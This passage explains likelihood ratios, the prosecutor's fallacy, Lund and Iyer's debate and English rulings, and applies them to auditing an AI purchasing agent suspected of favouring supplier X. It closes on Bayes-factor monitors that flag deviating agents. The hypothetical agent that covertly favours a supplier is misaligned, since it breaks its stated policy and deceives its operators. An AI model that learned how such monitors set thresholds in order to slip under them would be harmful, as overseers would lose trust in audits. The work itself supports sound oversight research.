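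De Roo, Stevens and de Poot (2025), in *The impact of institutional authority on forensic evidence evaluation*, tested whether legal professionals notice when an expert commits the prosecutor's fallacy. Seventy-one judges, 48 defence lawyers and 14 prosecutors each read one sound report and one flawed report, about bloodstains or a post-mortem examination. The flawed reports contained three unsupported claims and two instances of the fallacy. On average, participants' assessments of the flawed and sound reports did not differ significantly.

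The reports carried the logo of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, the police or an invented company. Participants who missed the flaws examined a report less critically, particularly when it came from a well-known institution. An adjudicator might similarly accept a faulty calculation from a leading AI company more readily than one from an unknown auditor.

### Confusion or reasonable distrust

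A reader whose effective ratio is low may have doubted the expert's figure rather than misunderstood it. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, the expert admitted under cross-examination that the reported ratio allowed only for coincidence, not for laboratory errors or planted evidence.

They therefore asked participants to estimate all three risks, and calculated the ratio that each person's own estimates implied:

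1 ÷ (f + m × (1 − f) + e × (1 − m) × (1 − f))

Here f is the probability that someone framed an innocent defendant, m is the probability of a coincidental match, and e is the probability that the laboratory wrongly reports one. If m is 1 in a million, e is 1 in 1,000 and f is 1 in 100, the result is about 91, and someone with these beliefs should use that in place of a reported ratio of a million.

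Participants who ticked a level on the list gave DNA evidence about as much weight as their own estimates implied, but they gave shoeprint evidence only about a thirtieth of the implied weight. Among participants who stated odds in their own numbers, the median likelihood ratio implied by their estimates was 98, but the median ratio they used was 1.5. The kinds of distrust they described account for only part of that gap.

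People may also doubt a type of evidence for reasons that these three risks do not capture. In Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, 897 mock jurors were more sceptical of voice comparison than of fingerprints, and the odds of a guilty verdict were about seven times as high with fingerprints. Thompson and colleagues likewise found higher effective ratios among participants who had a higher opinion of the expert's testimony.

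Researchers' questions can also make sensible readers look confused. Seven of the 17 papers reported a ratio for whether a trace came from the defendant but asked participants about guilt. Suppose the ratio for a fingerprint is 1,000, and an innocent defendant has a 5% chance of having left a print there. If a guilty defendant would certainly have left one, the correct ratio for guilt is 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001), or about 20. A participant who used 20 would appear to have ignored most of the evidence if judged against 1,000.

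Distrust could explain why ratios of 450 and 495,000 have similar effects, but the same level of distrust would not explain why participants responded almost equally to ratios of 5 and 55. A reader who thinks a mistake would produce a false match for 1 innocent person in 200 should treat the first two ratios as about 139 and 200, but should still treat a ratio of 55 as about nine times as strong as a ratio of 5.

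Distrust can't explain the weak evidence effect either. Doubting an expert brings the effective ratio closer to 1, but gives readers no reason to go below 1 unless they think the evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Distrust also doesn't explain why people who ticked a level gave the evidence far more weight than people who wrote down odds, since people were randomly assigned to the two methods.

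Morrison and colleagues propose asking participants both what odds they now believe and what the odds would be if they applied the expert's ratio exactly. In the purchasing agent's case, an adjudicator who started at 10% might answer 25% to the first question and 91% to the second. That adjudicator understands the ratio of 90 but doubts it, whereas one who answers 25% to both has misunderstood it.

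## What a report on an accused agent should say

Even an adjudicator who can apply a likelihood ratio of 90 exactly needs prior odds to multiply it by. The expert could also choose the prior odds and report a probability of deviation, but most writers on forensic evidence think this is not the expert's job.

### Who supplies the prior

On the dominant view, the expert reports only the likelihood ratio and the adjudicator supplies the prior. *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for experts in England and Wales, leaves it to the judge or jury to decide which account is true, because that depends on all the evidence.

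An expert usually sees only a small part of that evidence. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives the example of a comparison that links a fired cartridge to a gun with a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If the police found the gun by searching a database of 100,000 equally likely guns, the posterior odds that it fired the cartridge are only about 1 to 10. If detectives had already narrowed the search to ten guns, the same comparison would give odds of about 1,100 to 1. The marks on the cartridge are the same in both cases, so the examiner can't tell from them which prior is right.

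An expert who supplies the prior may also cause evidence to be counted twice. Suppose the expert examining the purchasing agent hears that supplier X paid for the operator's staff party and therefore chooses a higher prior. An adjudicator who hears about the party from another witness will then count it again.

Thompson (2018), in *How Should Forensic Scientists Present Source Conclusions?*, says that the formats lay people understand most easily are the hardest to justify. For example, an examiner who reports a 99% chance that a suspect made a bite mark has assumed a prior probability that the suspect made it.

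A compromise is to report the likelihood ratio and show how it changes some example priors. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, quote sample wording by Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues for a ratio of 1,000. In it, the expert explains that prior odds of 1 to 1 would become 1,000 to 1, and that smaller prior odds would give a smaller result. But prior odds of 1 to 1 are a poor example, because they are the only odds at which the prosecutor's fallacy gives the right answer. Showing several priors avoids this problem, although the expert's selection may still influence the adjudicator. An adjudicator who sees results for priors from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 might never consider 1 in 100,000.

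Disputes about agents differ from most criminal cases in that an auditor who has tested hundreds of comparable operators may know much more than the adjudicator about how often they deviate. The auditor can report that rate as separate evidence, with its source, so that an adjudicator who rejects the comparison group can still use the ratio.

### The ratio depends on the alternative

The expert can calculate a ratio without knowing how common deviation is, but not without assuming how a deviating agent would behave. The purchasing agent gave X 5 of 20 tied orders, and its claimed policy gives X 5% of ties. The Bayes factor for the same log varies greatly with the alternative:

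| What the agent does if it deviates | Expected wins for X in 20 ties | Bayes factor for 5 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Picks X in 15% of ties | 3 | 46 |
| Picks X in 25% of ties | 5 | 90 |
| Picks X in 60% of ties | 12 | 0.6 |
| Picks X in every tie | 20 | 0 |
| Picks X at some rate above 5%, all rates equally likely | 10.5 on average | 22 |

At a rate of 60%, each win for X is 12 times as probable as under the claimed policy, but each loss is only 0.42 times as probable. With five wins and 15 losses, the evidence slightly favours compliance. It would be evenly balanced at a rate of about 58%. If the accuser alleges that somebody programmed the agent to choose X every time, the 15 ties that X lost refute the allegation.

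The figure of 22 is the average of the Bayes factors for all rates between 5% and 100%. It is much lower than 90 because about 44% of that range lies above 58%, where the log is evidence against deviation. Averaging only over rates from 5% to 50% would give 46. This narrower range is reasonable because someone who wanted to favour X discreetly would probably avoid very high rates. But the expert should choose it before seeing how many ties X won.

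An accuser's expert could therefore report 90 and an operator's expert 0.6 without either making an arithmetic mistake. To compare the reports, the adjudicator needs to know which alternative each expert used and why.

### Whether the adjudicator can use the expert's ratio

Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, made this dependence part of a broader objection. They are statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and they argue that Bayes' rule describes how one person's beliefs should fit together:

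adjudicator's posterior odds = adjudicator's ratio × adjudicator's prior odds

When an expert supplies a ratio for the adjudicator to use, the calculation becomes:

adjudicator's posterior odds = expert's ratio × adjudicator's prior odds

Lund and Iyer say that Bayesian theory does not support substituting the expert's likelihood ratio for the adjudicator's own, because the expert's ratio contains personal judgements that the adjudicator may not share. If an agent could deviate in several ways, the probability of the evidence given deviation is an average over those ways, weighted by the expert's prior probability for each.

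Suppose one adjudicator thinks a deviating agent would pick X either 15% or 25% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. This adjudicator's ratio is (46 + 90) ÷ 2, or 68. Another thinks people who tamper with agents do it boldly, and gives the 60% rate a weight of 0.8 and the other two rates 0.1 each. That gives a ratio of 0.1 × 46 + 0.1 × 90 + 0.8 × 0.6, or about 14. An expert who reports 22 has used weights that neither adjudicator accepts.

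Lund and Iyer (2022) suggest that the adjudicator treat the expert's figure as new evidence. The adjudicator would ask how likely this expert was to report such a figure if the agent had deviated, and how likely if it had complied. In their example, an expert compares glass from a suspect's clothing with glass from a broken window. The recipient of the expert's report has little idea what ratios the method usually gives for glass from the same window or from different ones, so even an extreme ratio has little effect on what the recipient believes.

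Such a recipient needs results from tests in which somebody else knew the right answer. Lund and Iyer point out that a person who doesn't know the chemistry can still understand that examiners made no false matches in 100 blind tests. No errors in 100 tests is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, so on this evidence alone a cautious recipient would not treat a reported match as having a ratio much above 33, even if the report gives a very large one.

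### The replies to Lund and Iyer

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, called the objection a straw man. They agreed that adjudicators must form their own ratios, and said that nobody had recommended otherwise. In their account, the expert explains the ratio and the methods behind it, lawyers cross-examine the expert, and the jury accepts, rejects or modifies the figure. They also doubted that jurors think in odds at all. They worried about the criticism's practical effect, because someone had used it in an Australian case 11 days after it appeared.

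Some people had in fact recommended the substitution. Lund and Iyer later quoted a 1992 text by Robertson and Vignaux, who proposed that an expert tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Robertson also signed the reply by Gittelson and colleagues. More recently, Cuellar recommended that the decision-maker use the expert's ratio directly, but noted that further work should consider how trustworthy the expert is.

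Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), in a commentary also titled *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, defended the ratio with an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. He assumed that the value of evidence depends only on its probability under each of the two hypotheses, and that adding an irrelevant fact should not change that value. For example, if the expert reads the purchasing agent's log, then tosses a coin and gets heads, the probability of the log and the toss together is half that of the log alone. It falls from 0.22% to 0.11% under the claimed policy and from 20.2% to 10.1% under the 25% alternative, so the ratio is still 90. Good showed that only the ratio, or something calculated from it, always stays the same when an irrelevant fact is added.

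Good's argument is a strong reason to summarise evidence as a ratio, but it does not determine whose probabilities the ratio should use, which was Lund and Iyer's main concern. In practice, the two sides ask experts for much the same information. Gittelson and colleagues want experts to explain their hypotheses, probabilities and methods, and how those methods performed in validation tests. Lund and Iyer put more emphasis on the test results and less on the ratio. A report can include both the ratio and the test results, so an adjudicator who doubts the ratio can calculate another.

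### What the English courts decided

English courts have accepted that the strength of a DNA match depends on the other evidence, but they have not wanted jurors to combine the two with a formula.

In *Regina v Adams* (1996), the defendant's DNA matched a sample from a rape, but he did not fit the victim's description and she had not picked him out. The statistician Donnelly writes in *Appealing statistics* that the chance that an innocent person would match seemed to be 1 in 200 million. He explained Bayes' theorem to the judge and jury.

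The theorem can help a defendant in this position. Suppose 20 million men could have committed the crime and were equally suspect at first. The match then gives odds of about 10 to 1 that the defendant was the attacker. But the victim did not recognise him. If that was ten times as likely with an innocent man as with the attacker, the odds fall to even.

The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal but objected to the method, saying it took jurors into "inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". It pointed out that jurors who broadly agreed about the evidence might still choose different numbers, and that the average would represent nobody's view.

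A panel judging an agent would have the same difficulty. Suppose one member's prior that the purchasing agent deviated is 1 in 100 and another's is 1 in 10. With a Bayes factor of 22, their posterior probabilities are 18% and 71%, which average about 45%. If they average their priors first and then apply the factor, they get 56%. Whether deviation seems more likely than not depends on when they take the average, so panel members have good reason to discuss their disagreements before doing any arithmetic.

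Three months later, in *Regina v Doheny, Adams* (1996), which involved a different man named Adams, the same court gave judges a simpler way to explain a match. It recommended telling jurors that perhaps four or five men in the area could have left the stain and that the defendant is one of them. The jury then decides, on all the evidence, whether it is sure that he left it. The judge can therefore leave the prior to the jury without mentioning priors.

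The direction works because the guilty man was certain to match, but a deviating agent is not certain to produce a particular log. About 1 in 446 agents that follow the claimed policy get exactly 5 wins in 20, compared with about 1 in 5 agents that pick X 25% of the time. An adjudicator who hears only the first figure may assume a likelihood ratio of 446, which is nearly five times too high. A similar direction for agents would need to include both figures.

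The ruling in R v T (2010) concerned experts themselves. *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) describes an expert who compared marks at a murder scene with the defendant's trainers. The pattern on the soles appeared on 20% of the shoes in a laboratory database, which gave a likelihood ratio of 5. About half of the relevant trainers would have had similar wear, which gave a ratio of 2. Shoe size and damage brought the combined ratio to about 100. The jury was given none of these figures, only the expert's opinion that there was "moderate" scientific support for the claim that the defendant's shoes had made the marks.

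Under cross-examination, the expert gave different numbers. The manufacturer had distributed about 786,000 pairs with this sole over roughly ten years, about 3% of them in the defendant's size. Shops had sold about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that only about 1 pair in 13,000 would match, which would make a match far stronger evidence than a ratio of 100 implies.

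The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal and criticised the expert's report for hiding how he had reached his conclusion. It also ruled that footwear examiners should not use likelihood ratios, because their data were too unreliable, and suggested that some should say only that a shoe "could have made" the mark. Redmayne and colleagues welcomed the demand for transparency but not the proposed wording. Any other shoe with the same sole could have made the mark too, and jurors may assume that the prosecution would not mention the match unless it was important. Morrison (2012) argued in *The likelihood ratio framework and forensic evidence in court* that the court had misunderstood the framework, which is a way of reasoning and does not require a database. In a later judgment published by The National Archives, the court confirmed that experts may evaluate evidence without reliable statistics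 if their opinion has another basis that is reliable enough.

These rulings do not bind a platform or a contractual arbiter, but they show where a report on an agent is weakest. The claimed policy gives the probability of the log if the agent complied, so this half of the ratio has a firm statistical basis. The probability if the agent deviated depends on an alternative that someone had to choose, and a report that omits that alternative repeats the fault the court criticised in R v T.

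### Numbers, words and verbal scales

Small changes in wording can make a correct statement false. The statements below all describe the purchasing agent's log and use the averaged ratio of 22.

| Type of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct ratio | "Five wins in 20 are about 22 times more probable if the agent favoured X than if it followed its claimed policy." |
| Transposed | "The agent is about 22 times more likely to have favoured X than to have followed its claimed policy." |
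| Verbal scale | "The log provides moderate support for the hypothesis that the agent favoured X, relative to the hypothesis that it followed its claimed policy." |
| Vague | "The log is consistent with the agent having favoured X." |

The transposed statement would be true only if the prior odds were even, and the vague one would be true of almost any log.

Morrison and colleagues give two versions of a verbal scale based on a guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes:

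| Likelihood ratio | How probable the findings are under one hypothesis compared with the other | Support for the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | About equally probable | None for either |
| 2 to 10 | Slightly more probable | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | More probable | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Appreciably more probable | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Much more probable | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Far more probable | Very strong |
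| 1,000,000 or more | Exceedingly more probable | Extremely strong |

Under this guideline, the expert first assigns a number and then finds the matching phrase. *Current state*, a 2026 review of how experts assess DNA transfer, notes that British and Australian guidance is less strict and sometimes allows words alone. The international standard *Forensic sciences* (ISO 21043-4:2025) covers both quantitative and qualitative opinions. Its example scales are in an annex provided for information only, so laboratories can follow the standard without adopting a particular set of bands.

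A phrase such as "moderate support" gives much less information than the ratio it stands for. On the European scale, the purchasing agent's ratios of 22, 46 and 90 all count as moderate support. With a prior of 1 in 10, a ratio at the bottom of the moderate band gives a 53% probability of deviation, and one near the top gives 92%. Ratios of 99 and 101 are almost the same but fall into different bands.

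An adjudicator also cannot multiply a phrase such as "moderate support" by prior odds, as Lund and Iyer point out, or reliably combine two such phrases. Suppose two independent logs each provide moderate support for deviation. If both likelihood ratios are 12, their product is 144, which is moderately strong support, but if both are 90, it is 8,100, which is strong support.

The bands are also arbitrary, and the same phrase can mean different things on different scales. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (2026) notes that the psychologists Lee and Wagenmakers call a Bayes factor between 30 and 100 "very strong evidence". The purchasing agent's factor of 90 would be very strong on their scale but only moderate on the European one. Earlier guidance from the UK regulator used "much more probable" for ratios from 100 to 1,000, while the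 European scale uses it only for ratios above 1,000.

Thompson warns that a precise figure can make a rough personal judgement look more exact than it is, and that vague words can hide how little data an expert has. An expert can avoid both problems by giving a number with a range and explaining where it came from. If the adjudicator also wants a phrase, the expert can add one and attach the whole scale it comes from.

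### A specimen report

Existing forensic guidance covers most of what a report on an agent needs. The Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to state the hypotheses, the results and the background information they used, along with any data, statistical methods and validation results that the case requires. *Communicating Forensic Findings* (Koch, 2025) summarises a NIST workshop at which the statistician Hal Stern similarly said that anyone assessing evidence should consider at least two hypotheses, explain their assumptions, support those assumptions with relevant data, and state how uncertain the assessment is.

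The example below applies these ideas to the purchasing agent. It is not an existing standard for AI agents, and its checks and test results are invented.

> We compared two explanations for the tied orders that the purchasing agent gave to supplier X. Either the agent followed its claimed policy, which gives X 5% of ties at random, or something made it pick X more often. Before opening the log, we decided to treat all rates above 5% as equally likely. We used all 20 ties logged since installation, and X won 5 of them. The rival supplier who complained had seen no other agent's log. This result is about 22 times as probable if the agent favoured X as it is if the agent followed its claimed policy. The ratio would be 46 if the agent picked X 15% of the time, 90 at 25% and 0.6 at 60%. We found no split orders or software changes that could have linked the ties, but we could not check whether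 any ties are missing from the log. In tests, exactly 5 wins appeared in 24 of 10,000 logs from agents known to follow the policy, and in 2,011 of 10,000 logs from agents altered to pick X 25% of the time. Our software misread the winner in 1 of 5,000 test ties. These figures do not give the probability that the agent deviated, or show that deviation is more likely than compliance. That also depends on the other evidence and on how common such deviation is, which we have not assessed.

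An adjudicator can use the test results to check the ratio without trusting the expert's formula. Dividing 2,011 by 24 gives 84, close to the calculated 90. Because 24 is a small count, the results are compatible with any ratio from about 56 to 131.

The admission about missing ties is important because if the log had omitted 20 more ties, all of which X lost, the true record would be 5 wins in 40, and the ratio for a 25% rate would fall from 90 to 0.8. An adjudicator who reads the admission can ask the operator for purchase records from another system. As with laboratory errors in DNA tests, an innocent cause that nobody has ruled out limits how strong the evidence can be.

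The last paragraph of the specimen follows the model text in the Regulator's guidance.

The expert can also attach a table showing how the ratio would change different priors, without recommending any of them:

| Probability of deviation before the log | After the log, with a factor of 22 | After the log, with a factor of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.2% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 71% | 91% |

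The factor of 22 suits an adjudicator who suspects that the agent favoured X but has no idea how strongly. The factor of 90 is right only if every agent that favours X does so in 25% of ties. With either factor, the prior should be the probability that the agent favoured X. The probability that it deviated in any way would be too high, because many deviations have nothing to do with X.

In each row of the table, both factors put the probability of deviation on the same side of 50%. For priors between about 1.1% and 4.3%, they put it on opposite sides. This range includes the 2.5% prior for the earlier operator with one confirmed deviation in ten audits, so the parties in that case would have good reason to argue about how strongly a deviating agent would favour X. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, they could skip the argument if the adjudicator only needs to know whether deviation is more likely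 than not.

### A Bayes factor above 100

Some reports will come from monitors that update a Bayes factor after every action and raise an alarm when it passes 100. If the agent complies with its policy, a properly computed factor has at most a 1% chance of ever passing 100, but this guarantee is easy to misread.

For a log of fixed length, the guarantee follows from the definition of the Bayes factor, which is the log's probability under deviation divided by its probability under the claimed policy. The average factor among agents that follow the policy is the sum, over all logs possible under the policy, of each log's factor times its probability under the policy. The policy probabilities cancel, leaving the probabilities under deviation, which add up to at most 1. The average factor is therefore at most 1. This means at most 1 in 100 of these agents can have a factor above 100, because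 a larger share would by itself push the average above 1. Ville's inequality extends this limit to a monitor that checks after every action.

"Properly computed" means that the expert fixed the alternative before seeing the data. The alternative can be an average over rates if the expert chose that average in advance. An expert who picks the best-fitting rate after seeing the results gets larger factors. For 20 ties, this raises the average factor among compliant agents from 1 to about 6, so the same argument guarantees only that at most about 6 in 100 compliant agents will get a factor above 100.

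A compliant agent had at most a 1% chance of ever passing 100. An accuser would commit the prosecutor's fallacy by concluding from this that this agent is at least 99% likely to have deviated.

Suppose that 1,000 of a million monitored agents deviate. As many as 9,990 of the 999,000 compliant agents could eventually pass the alarm threshold of 100. Even if every deviating agent also passes it, as few as about 9% of the agents that trigger an alarm could have deviated.
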